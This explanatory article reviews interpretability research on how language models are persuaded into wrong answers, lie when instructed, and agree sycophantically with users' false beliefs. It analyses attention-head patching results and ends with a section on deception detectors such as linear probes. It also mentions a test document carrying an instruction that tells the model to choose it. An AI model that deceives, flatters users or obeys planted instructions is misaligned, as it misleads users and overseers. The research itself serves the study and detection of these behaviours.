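A language model that answers a question correctly may switch to a wrong answer after reading an argument for it. The argument might have damaged the information the model uses to answer, or it might have changed which answer option the model attends to. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, measured how much of the switch comes from attention weights alone. They tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

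### Clean and persuasive prompts

The study uses 489 factual questions, each with four options and nine appeals for a particular wrong answer. Three appeals rely on logic, three on credibility and three on emotion. Every prompt contains an instruction to put accuracy before agreeing with the user, then the question, a statement from the user and options A to D. In the statement, the user either says they have no preferred answer (the clean prompt) or argues for that wrong answer (the persuasive prompt). One question has the options Vasco da Gama, Ferdinand Magellan, Christopher Columbus and Marco Polo. The correct answer is Magellan, but in one appeal the user promotes Columbus as a skilled navigator whose journals record his voyages.

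The options come after the appeal, so the appeal can change both the keys and the values at the options. Unlike Nanda's paired sentences about John and Mary, the prompts alone therefore do not isolate routing.

When a model had answered the clean prompt correctly, the appeals led it to a wrong answer in 34% (Gemma) to 63% (OLMo) of cases. For the patching experiments, Sun and colleagues started with the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly and kept only the appeals that switched a model to the promoted answer. The chosen option also had to lead the others by at least 10 percentage points of probability in both prompts. For Llama, this left 277 of 1,179 pairs, from 64 questions. The patching results therefore describe only clear cases of successful persuasion.

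### Decision heads

Sun and colleagues first ran each model on the persuasive prompt while replacing one head's output with its output from the clean prompt. In Llama, replacing the output of head 24 in layer 17 raised the correct option's probability by an average of 47.28 points. The next most effective of the model's 1,024 heads raised it by 12.00 points. Gemma and OLMo also each have one head that stands out, and Qwen has two. They call these decision heads. Replacing the outputs of Qwen's two heads separately raised the probability by 28 and 36 points, but replacing both raised it by 80, more than the sum.

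The outputs of Llama's decision head form four clusters, one for each option, arranged roughly like the corners of a tetrahedron. Three dimensions capture 84.54% of the variation. Replacing only the part of the output in those dimensions raised the correct option's probability by 50.41 points, while replacing the rest of the output lowered it by 0.36. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the correct option's cluster to the promoted option's cluster.

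This jump could come from routing or from content. To see what the head copies, the researchers passed the average vector for each option's tokens through the OV circuit and compared the result with the head's average output for each option. In the first version of the study, the cosine similarity was 0.944 to 0.985 when the options matched and negative when they did not. The head therefore copies the identity of whichever option it attends to.

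### Patching only the attention pattern

Sun and colleagues then used pattern patching on the decision heads, copying only the clean run's attention weights on the list of options into the persuasive run. The table shows the average increase in the correct option's probability, in percentage points.

| Model and head | Whole output | Attention pattern only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 17, head 24 | 47.28 | 42.10 |
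| Gemma, layer 29, head 11 | 65.72 | 56.87 |
| OLMo, layer 18, head 19 | 36.42 | 27.05 |
| Qwen, layer 24, head 29 | 28.36 | 19.93 |
| Qwen, layer 24, head 31 | 36.10 | 28.16 |

In Llama, restoring the attention pattern achieves 89% of the effect of restoring the whole output, even though the values still come from the persuasive run. In the other models the share is 70 to 87%.

It would be a mistake to credit the remaining 5.18 points in Llama to content. Let $L$ be the positions in the list of options, $v_j$ the content at position $j$, and $o$ everything the head reads from outside the list. If the patch copies the weights within the list exactly, the difference between the clean output and the patched one is

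$$h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{patched}} = \sum_{j \in L} A_j^{\text{clean}} \left( v_j^{\text{clean}} - v_j^{\text{pers}} \right) + \left( o^{\text{clean}} - o^{\text{pers}} \right)$$

The first term includes the effect of changed content and its interaction with the changed attention weights. The second term includes any change in how much the head attends to the appeal, the question or the instructions, which is also routing. The clean prompt contains no appeal, so there are no attention weights on the appeal to copy.

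In a second task, the models chose the best of four web documents for a search query, after someone had rewritten one document to make it more attractive to AI search engines. This time, the researchers patched the attention weights on the documents as well as on the options. In Llama, patching the pattern gave a gain of 31.91 points and patching the whole output gave 32.19. The two gains were also nearly equal in OLMo, but in Gemma the pattern gave 22.91 points and the whole output 27.57. The gap almost disappears in Llama and OLMo, which suggests that including the documents matters, though the change of task may be part of the reason.

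### The option-routing feature

To find out what determines these attention weights, Sun and colleagues looked for one direction on the query side, $u_q$, and one on the key side, $u_k$, that together reproduce a decision head's attention scores as closely as possible. Leaving out scaling and rotary encodings, the approximation is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \left(u_q^\top x_i\right)\left(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k\right)\left(u_k^\top x_j\right)$$

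where $i$ is the last position in the prompt. The first factor is the same for every position the head might read from, and it was positive in every test prompt. The second is a constant set by the weights. These two factors make the attention pattern sharper or flatter, but only the third determines which position scores highest. Sun and colleagues call $u_k$ the option-routing feature.

Suppose the first two factors multiply to 3, and the feature has a strength of 2 at Magellan and 1 at Columbus. The scores are then 6 and 3, and between these two positions the softmax gives Magellan 95% of the weight. If the appeal reverses the two strengths, Columbus gets 95% of the weight, and the head copies "C" instead of "B".

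The researchers fitted the directions to attention scores, not to answers, and tested them on held-out questions. The resulting "rank-one" approximation simplifies the head considerably, but it usually finds a position that the head attends to strongly. On average, the position it ranked first received only 0.002 to 0.068 less attention from the head than the position that received the most.

They then used the feature to steer the models. Decision heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option. The researchers removed the feature from all of a head's keys and added a large amount of it to the key at one option's line break. They targeted each of the four options in turn, so an intervention with no influence on the answer would match the targeted option 25% of the time. The models selected the targeted option in 56% (Llama), 76% (Gemma), 88% (OLMo) and 90% (Qwen) of trials.

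Two controls had almost no effect. Steering the value at the same line break, with the attention weights held fixed, gave exactly 25% in all four models, and adding a random direction to the key gave 24.9 to 25%. The value control shows that the feature works through attention. It doesn't rule out an influence from content, because a direction chosen for its effect on keys might not be one that the OV circuit reads.

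### How an appeal reaches the options

The feature has to reach the option tokens before the decision head reads them. To trace its source, Sun and colleagues replaced only the promoted answer's name in each appeal with a phrase such as "a person", and kept the versions that no longer misled the model. They then looked for earlier heads that attend to the appeal and whose outputs at the options affect the answer, and selected eight in each model.

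Copying the outputs of all eight heads from the original persuasive prompt into the anonymised one made the models less likely to answer correctly. This reproduced 72% of the difference between the two prompts in Llama, 66% in OLMo, 32% in Qwen and 12% in Gemma. Copying in the opposite direction undid 63% of the difference in Gemma, so Gemma's weak result depends on the direction of copying.

From the promoted option's text, these heads gave 39.7% of their attention to the appeal. The promoted name received 28.6% of that attention, although it made up 5.5% of the appeal's tokens. Most of the rest went to other words and punctuation, so the heads do more than look up a name. Another experiment replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. Persuasion became less effective but still produced wrong answers in 21 to 39% of cases, and the same decision heads had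 the largest effects.

Sun and colleagues tested how the earlier heads affect the answer by patching the attention outputs of one earlier layer at a time and recording how the decision heads' attention changed. Replaying only the new attention pattern in an otherwise unchanged run reproduced much of the patch's effect on the answer. Holding the original pattern fixed while patching the earlier layer removed much of that effect.

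This is an example of K-composition, because information about the appeal enters the decision head's keys at the options. But the experiments on the earlier heads replaced their whole outputs, so the results don't separate where those heads attend from what they copy.

### Correcting the keys

If persuasion works through the keys, changing the keys should make a model harder to persuade. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction for each decision head:

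$$k_j' = k_j + B\, C^\top x_j$$

The matrices $B$ and $C$ have two columns each, so this is a rank-2 correction. It applies only when the head reads from the last position, and it leaves the queries, the values and the original weights unchanged. Training encouraged the head to attend more to the correct option than to the promoted one, and encouraged the model to answer correctly despite the appeal and to keep its answers to clean prompts unchanged.

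The table shows results on held-out questions that the models had originally answered correctly. The last column is the share of clean prompts on which the corrected model gave its original answer.

| Model | Accuracy under persuasion, before | After | Gain in points | Clean answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.70% | 75.13% | 21.43 | 95.24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.61% | 79.91% | 12.30 | 95.74% |
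| OLMo 2 7B | 48.81% | 90.08% | 41.27 | 96.43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.38% | 75.13% | 22.75 | 95.24% |

Training the same correction on random heads changed accuracy by less than one point. The corrections also worked on a kind of appeal left out of training, such as emotional appeals, with gains of 8.5 to 45.2 points.

The correction changed about one in 20 clean answers, and each change introduced an error because the original answers were all correct. In the document task, one document contained an instruction telling the model to choose it. The correction reduced how often the models chose that document from 47–84% to 2–37%, but it also changed more clean answers than in the previous task. When no document contained an instruction, the corrected models kept their original choices only 68–82% of the time. OLMo's rate of 2% may also be too low, because some of the targeted documents could have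 been the best choice without the instruction, and training penalised choosing them even then.

### What corrupted knowledge would predict

The appeal changes where the decision heads attend rather than corrupting the model's knowledge. In Llama, restoring the clean attention pattern raised the correct option's probability by 42.10 points. This would not have helped much if the content at the options were corrupted, because the heads would have copied the corrupted content. The heads' outputs alone might suggest corrupted knowledge, since they change from representing the right answer to representing the wrong one. That reading would point to the wrong repair, such as editing the facts stored in the MLPs. Patching MLP outputs had little effect, while changing the decision heads' keys made all four models more accurate.

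The appeal changes the option-routing feature before the decision head acts. That feature may reflect the model's assessment of which option is best, so the results do not show that the model still "believes" the right answer and merely attends to the wrong option. A probe trained to distinguish the correct option's tokens from the promoted option's in persuasive prompts was 81 to 90% accurate on held-out questions, but it might detect which option the appeal promotes, not which one is true.

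Decision heads also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of prompts in which the first gave too little information to answer a question and the second added the missing information. Patching the output of Llama's decision head from the second prompt into the first produced the newly supported answer in 44.6% of cases, the strongest effect of any head in the model. In the other models, the decision heads ranked between first and third by the same measure.

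A monitor that flagged every shift in these heads' attention as manipulation would therefore also flag justified changes of mind. Unchanged answers on clean prompts are an incomplete test of the key correction, because those prompts contain no new evidence and so cannot show whether the correction makes a model ignore good arguments too.

Harmful intent in a prompt can also change attention. In a study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent to each test item. Harm-detection features on the key side interacted with refusal features on the query side, which lowered the attention scores on the correct answer.

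### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already separated routing from content in a larger model. They studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions, and identified 32 heads and 13 MLPs that together accounted for 80% of the components' direct positive effect on the right answer. Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's logit.

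The letter "B" comes before the text of its option, so it cannot by itself indicate that option B is correct. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the end of the correct option's text and move information from there to the last position. Path patching showed that this information enters the queries of the correct letter heads. The content at each letter comes mainly from MLPs and is almost the same whether or not that option is correct, so the answer also depends on where the correct letter heads attend.

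Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions. On ordinary questions, patching in the resulting attention worked as well as using the full queries and keys. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to half of the loss in performance. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The values at the numbers appeared intact, but the heads barely attended to those positions. This last observation was informal, but it suggests that routing can fail on new inputs while the content remains usable.

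Sun and colleagues consider their decision heads closer to the content gatherers than to the correct letter heads, because the decision heads attend to the end of an option and not to its letter. The change in the decision heads' routing also comes from the keys, which contain the feature that selects an option, as they do for the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that for the correct letter heads, the keys instead stay the same and the query indicates which answer is correct.

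Attention heads that select an answer option by attending to the line break after it appear to be common. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) found them in the middle layers of 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each option by how well the last position's query matched the key at the option's line break, without rotary encodings. On one benchmark, the best head's choice was up to 27.4 points more accurate than the model's own answer. Setting the outputs of such heads to zero reduced accuracy almost to chance, but that test removes both routing and content.

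A feature in the keys cannot be the whole explanation for every prompt. If the question comes after the options, the option tokens cannot indicate which answer is correct, because the model processes them before the question. Yet the blog post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reports that models use almost the same heads in either order. The query must therefore help select the answer when the question comes last. Sun and colleagues always put the question and the appeal before the options, so the keys in their prompts can indicate the answer.

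All of their experiments also required the model to answer with a single letter from a fixed list. Free text may have no list of options for a head to select from, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same heads are responsible when an appeal changes a written answer.

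## What experiments on lying heads establish

Several studies have concluded that a small set of attention heads is responsible when a language model lies. "Lying" here usually means giving a false answer because the prompt asks for one, although the model answers the same question correctly when told to be honest. Most of these experiments replace or remove a head's whole output, so they can identify which heads matter, but not whether those heads attend to different positions or read different content when the model lies. In contrast, Sun and colleagues copied attention patterns without copying values, so they could attribute persuasion largely to routing.

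### Replacing the outputs of 46 heads

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true. They kept only statements that a smaller Llama model had judged correctly and confidently, so the large model almost certainly knew the answers. A system prompt told the model to be honest or to lie, and they wrote the start of its reply so that the next word would be "True" or "False". On statements about science, the model was right 96.2% of the time under the honest prompt and 4.4% under the lying one. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have been using its knowledge of the right answers to lie.

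Campbell and colleagues saved the heads' activations from the honest run and inserted them at the last 25 positions of the lying run. They patched each head just before its output matrix, where its activation, $\sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, combines routing and content.

Patching all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy to 63%. In a test on 50 statements, leaving a single head out of the patch lowered accuracy for only 46 of the 320. Patching just those 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, raised accuracy to 83%. The reverse patch, from the lying run into the honest one, lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 19.5%.

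Patching the same heads also worked with other topics and prompts, though not equally well. With another lying prompt, the patch raised accuracy to between 89% and 99% on all six topics. With the original prompts, accuracy reached only 40% on inventions and 46% on chemical elements.

The result also depended on how many positions the researchers patched:

| Positions patched | Accuracy on science statements |
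|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

Patching the last position alone had little effect, so these heads affect the answer mainly through what they write at earlier positions. That output can reach the answer only through later heads, either as content they move or by changing where they attend.

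This experiment shows that the outputs of 46 heads are enough to switch the model between lying and honesty in this setting. It does not show whether the switch comes from routing or content. Campbell and colleagues also leave open what the patch transfers. It could be a signal about the statement's truth, a signal of the intent to lie, or the answer word itself.

A pattern-only test would need honest and lying prompts whose tokens line up. Campbell and colleagues already had a suitable pair, since one prompt told the model to answer "in a truthful manner" and another "in a lying manner". If "truthful" and "lying" are the same number of tokens, the attention pattern from one run fits the other exactly.

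Later studies confirm that few heads are involved. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* (2024) covered 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and patching again pointed to a sparse set of layers and heads. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) replaced heads' outputs in honest runs with their average outputs from lying runs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the outputs of a handful of middle-layer heads produced most of the effect, while replacing those of the same number of random heads produced almost none. If the averages cover true and false statements alike, they cannot contain the answer to any one statement. That would suggest these heads pass on something more general, such as the instruction to lie.

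These experiments all patch whole outputs. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which studies deception during a model's written reasoning, does the same. It adds a useful control by also patching in activations from unrelated deceptive texts, to check that the effect depends on information from the honest run.

### Blocking attention at the chat template

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing routing in *Can LLMs Lie?* They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie when asked questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" In a chat model, a few template tokens between the question and the reply mark the end of one turn and the start of the next. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at these tokens, the top words in some layers were already false answers such as "Sydney".

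Huan and colleagues then set chosen attention weights to zero, five layers at a time, on 200 examples, and had a language model rate how good each lie was. The ratings fell when the template tokens could not attend to the subject of the question ("Australia") around layer 10, or to words such as "lie" and "deceive" around layers 11 and 12. They also fell when the researchers zeroed the attention output at the last position around layer 13. Huan and colleagues conclude that the template tokens gather the subject and the instruction, and that the last position then reads the result. They found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in somewhat later layers.

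Setting $A_{ij}$ to zero removes the term $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ from a head's output. This impairs the model's lying only if the head gave position $j$ some weight and the model used the content there. The experiment therefore shows that the path from "lie" to the template tokens is necessary for lying.

Stopping a lie by blocking a head does not show that the model lies because it routes information differently. A head that always attends to the verb in the instruction would carry "lie" from one prompt and "answer" from another with the same attention weights, and blocking it would still stop the lie.

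When the model answered truthfully, interventions at the template tokens had little effect. Huan and colleagues infer that the model uses these tokens as a scratchpad only for lying. The evidence is not enough to establish this, because the model can answer honestly without combining the question with an instruction that changes the answer. A closer comparison would be a harmless instruction of that kind, such as to name a country's largest city instead of its capital.

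Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this comparison matters. When a model lies, the direction that separates true from false statements turns until it nearly reverses in late layers. But they found the same kind of turn in the direction that separates left from right when a model described a scene from another person's viewpoint. They caution that their patching does not show that the turn causes the lie.

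Huan and colleagues searched greedily for individual heads, first choosing the one whose removal reduced lying most, then the one whose removal reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong when asked normally and almost always got wrong when told to lie. Zeroing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced false answers under the lying instruction to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. With 20 heads zeroed, the model correctly described Jeff Bezos as the founder of Amazon, whereas before it had made up a career for him as a cook.

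This shows that the model needs a few heads to follow an instruction to lie. It may also need them for other instructions.

### A measure that mixes routing and content

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the broadest claim. The paper is about sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. Pandey argues that the model registers the error and agrees anyway, because the same heads respond to false statements whether or not a user is asserting them. The evidence comes from twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and compares three tasks:

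- **Sycophancy:** the user states a belief about the answer to a question and asks "Am I correct?" The belief is wrong in one set of prompts and right in the other.
- **Factual lying:** the model judges whether a statement is true, and the statement is false in one set and true in the other. Nobody asks the model to lie. Pandey uses "lying" for any internal signal that distinguishes false statements from true ones.
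- **Instructed lying:** the prompt tells the model to be dishonest and assert a wrong answer, or to be honest.

For each task, Pandey ranks the heads by their write norm. If $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are a head's average outputs at the last position for the two sets of prompts, the write norm is

$$w = \lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert$$

For a single pair of prompts whose tokens line up, the write norm is the length of $\Delta h$, the change that the three-term identity splits into routing, content and their interaction. In the earlier example of a head that reads from two positions, swapping either the weights or the contents gives a write norm of 1.6, and swapping both gives zero. A high write norm can therefore come from a change in routing, in content or in both, and either or both may have changed even when it is low.

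Averaging over prompts also affects the ranking. A head that copies the answer in each prompt writes a different vector every time, and these differences largely cancel in the average. The measure therefore ranks heads higher when their output changes in the same way on every prompt.

### How many heads the tasks share

Pandey compared the highest-ranked heads for each pair of tasks, taking about $\sqrt{N}$ heads from a model with $N$. By chance, two such lists would have about one head in common. Across the twelve models, sycophancy and factual lying shared 40 to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. For seven models, Pandey also compared sycophancy with instructed lying:

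| Model | Top heads compared | Sycophancy and factual lying | Sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 (87%) | 6 (40%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 (62%) | 7 (27%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 (74%) | 25 (74%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 (75%) | 11 (34%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 (72%) | 20 (62%) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 (25%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 (71%) | 26 (36%) |

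The overlap in write norms is well above chance in all seven models, but it is smaller for lying in the ordinary sense in six of them. Pandey also notes that models from the same developer are not independent evidence, and that every test used a single turn of conversation.

A control suggests that much of the overlap relates to judging correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, another factual task that required judging correctness still shared 13 of its top 15 heads with sycophancy. Without that requirement, only 5 were shared.

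Pandey described head activation differences as a first-order estimate of importance and checked them by patching heads one at a time in three models. In the patching results, sycophancy and factual lying shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation between write norms and patching effects was 0.41 to 0.61. These results show that the two behaviors largely share their causally important heads in the two small models, but the evidence for Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker. Patching every head separately took too much compute for models with 32 billion parameters or more.

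Two tasks could also use the same heads but connect them differently. To test this, Pandey used path patching on connections between heads and from heads to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between sycophancy and factual lying. Across the 216 connections common to all three tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

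These correlations show that the tasks share their strongest connections. They may reveal little about weaker connections, because a few very large values can dominate a correlation. For factual lying in Gemma-2-2B, connections from shared heads had on average 355 times the effect of those from other heads.

Pandey's path patching does not separate a receiving head's query, key and value inputs. A change in the sender's output reaches the receiver through all three, so a connection could redirect the receiver's attention in one task and change what it copies in another, with equal effects on the answer. The role of each connection in Pandey's circuit is therefore underdetermined. Wang and colleagues patched only the name movers' queries, so they could conclude that the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention.

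### Removing the shared heads

When Pandey zeroed the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Zeroing other heads with similar output weights had a much smaller effect on the answer's logits. The shared heads therefore help this model avoid agreeing with a user's mistake, but it can judge statements about equally well without them.

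Pandey concludes that the circuit "controls deference, not knowledge". But zeroing the heads might also make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. A set of unrelated yes-or-no questions would detect this, but the accuracy test would not, because its answers are "True" and "False".

In another test, Pandey removed all attention heads and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. Two heads were enough to bring Gemma-2-2B's agreement back to its normal rate. With every other head removed, though, only those two can move information from the question to the last position, so a "yes" here is weak evidence that the model is responding to the user's belief.

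The effect of removing the shared heads differs between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false belief in the test set, and zeroing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. The shared heads therefore do not suppress agreement in every model.

In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages raised agreement by 3.5 points, which was not distinguishable from the effect of doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in large models. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream had a clearer effect, raising agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. That intervention does not separate routing from content either.

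The two Llama models, which share base weights but differ in later training, also show that the ranking of heads does not depend on how often a model is sycophantic. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% to 3.5%, yet the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. This fits Pandey's view that the heads register whether a belief is wrong while other parts of the model determine the response, so a head's high rank is not evidence that it produces agreement.

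Qwen3-8B's heads responded differently to wrong and right beliefs even though the model accepted every wrong one, so its activations distinguish errors that it agrees with. Gemma-2-2B provides weaker evidence because it rejected most of the wrong beliefs, and the write norm averages over all prompts that contain one. To show the same for a model that usually rejects wrong beliefs, one would have to analyse only the prompts on which it agreed.

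### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, argue that Pandey's heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". The user states an opinion in both sets of Pandey's sycophancy prompts, and the sets differ only in whether that opinion is correct. Chen and colleagues instead compared multiple-choice questions with and without an opinion, using only questions where the opinion changed the model's answer from correct to wrong.

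In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing head outputs at the last position with those from the run without an opinion restored the correct answer through two groups of heads. A second experiment distinguished the groups by swapping the letters of two answer options, which changes the correct letter without introducing an opinion. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both experiments, so they probably retrieve whichever answer the model gives. Some earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion.

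Removing a few of these earlier heads eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, removing Pandey's shared heads had made sycophancy more common. The two studies used different models and also different contrasts, and the choice of contrast affects which heads a study identifies.

The earlier heads do more than copy a letter. Of the 10 most influential heads, 8 were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, but only 4 were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues suggest that the opinion signal biases the later heads' retrieval, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small. Because they patched whole outputs, their experiments don't establish whether the signal changes where the later heads attend.

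### The same heads write in different directions

Even an accurate list of heads does not show what they write. Pandey also tested opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", which have no factual answer. In Gemma-2-2B, 4 heads ranked near the top for all three of opinions, sycophancy and factual lying, and in Llama-3.3-70B, 29 did. Both counts are far higher than chance would produce.

However, the direction for opinions was within about 8 degrees of perpendicular to the one for factual correctness (absolute cosine below 0.14). The vectors that a head wrote for sycophancy and factual lying were more closely aligned, with an average cosine of 0.43 to 0.81 over the top 20 heads, depending on the model. Comparing directions in the whole residual stream gave a similar range, 0.44 to 0.73.

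A single head with $d_{\text{head}} = 128$ can write in up to 128 mutually perpendicular directions. The result shows that the shared heads do not always write along a single "truth direction". It does not show whether the heads attend to different positions for opinions or find different content at similar positions.

The match between sycophancy and factual lying is also incomplete. In five of the six models tested, at least one of the top 20 heads had a negative cosine between its outputs for the two tasks, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tasks shared 41 of their top 100 SAE features, but sycophancy also shared 24 with a film-review sentiment task. Pandey therefore describes the shared features as part of a general system for evaluating statements, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

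Heads shared across tasks can have different effects in different models. When Pandey zeroed the heads common to all three tasks, Gemma-2-2B's logits shifted slightly towards agreeing with contested opinions, while Llama-3.3-70B agreed with them 6.5 points less often. Pandey therefore does not claim that the heads have one consistent role in opinions.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also found that three kinds of sycophancy share many heads. Of the 96 heads it removed one at a time, 26 mattered more for one kind, and none was specific to either of the other two.

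### What "a routing failure" could mean

Pandey concludes that sycophancy in aligned models is "a routing failure rather than a knowledge gap". "Routing" seems to refer here to how the model uses a signal. The heads register that the belief is wrong, but later components still produce agreement. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses the word similarly, for late changes in which answer a model selects, and acknowledges that its probes cannot prove causally that such routing occurs. Neither paper uses the word to refer specifically to attention weights.

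The term "routing failure" conflicts with Pandey's own observations if it describes where the shared heads attend. In Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attend to the same positions whether the user's belief is right or wrong, mainly punctuation, template markers and words such as "Am" and "correct". Pandey concludes that the information about correctness is "already in the value vectors at the attended positions". The write norm of these heads therefore reflects mostly content. This evidence comes from inspecting attention patterns in one model, without an intervention.

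The shared heads write their signal at the last position, where the model also produces its answer, so no other head has to carry it there. Routing could still fail in later heads if the signal enters their queries and changes where they attend. Alternatively, later heads or MLPs could write a stronger vector in favour of agreement without any change in attention.

Some evidence suggests that MLPs play a role. In Qwen2.5-72B, removing a single late MLP shifted the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing by up to 4.70, but only modestly changed what the shared heads wrote along the sycophancy direction. An override in an MLP would not involve attention.

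A pattern-only test could settle whether attention is responsible:

1. Write two prompts that contain the same false belief and whose tokens line up, such as "I believe … Am I correct?" and "They believe … Are they correct?"
2. Select the beliefs that the model accepts in the first prompt and rejects in the second.
3. In the run that accepts the belief, insert the later heads' attention patterns from the other run, one layer at a time, and leave the values in that layer unchanged.
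4. Repeat with only the values replaced, and then test both changes in the opposite direction to reveal any interaction.

If the attention patterns alone make the model reject the belief, sycophancy on these prompts is a failure of attention routing. If only the values do, the failure is in the content that attention moves. If neither has much effect, the cause may be in the MLPs.

The closest existing test is in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which compared two versions of each model, from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, on multiple-choice questions with misleading cues such as "I think the answer is B". The later version was more easily swayed by the cues. Because both versions read the same prompt, their attention patterns cover the same token positions.

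Gupta and colleagues ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers and its own weights for everything else. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this moved the cue's effect 61 to 73% of the way to the other version's level. In a second round of controls, swapping patterns in random sets of six layers moved it less than 30% of the way. Some earlier random sets in Tulu had worked as well as the chosen layers, but those sets included a layer with a head that is important for following cues.

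They also swapped the queries, keys and values separately. In OLMo, the queries alone accounted for 54 to 57% of the difference. In Tulu, each of the three accounted for 33 to 50%, and the queries had the largest effect. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed both where Tulu's heads attended and what they read.

This shows that routing affects how strongly a suggestion sways these two models on multiple-choice questions. It does not settle Pandey's claim, because the test compares two versions of a model rather than accepted and rejected beliefs within one model. Pandey's prompts also have no list of options, and Gupta and colleagues found that the heads behind cue-following play only a modest role in free-form answers.

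## What deception detectors read

A deception detector uses measurements from inside a model to tell deceptive responses from honest ones. It does not have to explain why the model deceives. The meaning of a high score depends on what the detector measures.

| Detector | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The residual stream at one position, or an average over several | Where heads attend, and whether any head reads that position |
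| Attention probe | The residual stream, weighted by the probe's own choice of positions | Where the model's heads attend |
| Attention statistics | Where the model's heads attend | What those heads move |
| Attribution-graph detector | Contributions that multiply attention weights by content | Why the heads attended where they did |
| Activation-to-text monitor | The residual stream at one position, translated into words | Where heads attend, and whether any head reads that position |

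### What enters a probe's score

A linear probe with direction $w$ gives position $i$ the score $w^\top x_i + b$, where $b$ is a constant. Since the residual stream is a sum, the score is too. Leaving out normalisation,

$$w^\top x_i = w^\top x_i^{(0)} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; w^\top W^h_{OV}\, x_j + \sum_k w^\top \mathrm{MLP}_k$$

where $h$ runs over the heads in earlier layers and $x_j$ is the stream as each head reads it. Suppose a head gives position $j$ a weight of 0.2, and the content there would add 5 to the score at full attention. The head then adds 1. Raising the weight to 0.8 increases this to 4, but so does raising the content's value to 20. A probe measures what has arrived at a position, and its score can change because of routing or content.

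The score also doesn't measure whether the model uses the signal later. A later head at position $m$ adds $A_{mi} W_{OV}\, x_i$ to the stream there, so it passes the signal on only if it attends to position $i$ and its OV circuit preserves the direction that carries the signal. A probe can be perfectly accurate even if no later head passes the signal on and no MLP uses it.

### Probes for prompted deception

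In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes on strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that these probes performed strongly in several settings, but that the researchers stressed they were not robust enough to be the only defence.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had four Qwen 2.5 models and two DeepSeek reasoning models argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes on the residual stream at the last position to tell the two apart. The probes did no better than guessing in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80% accuracy in the larger Qwen models and over 90% in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

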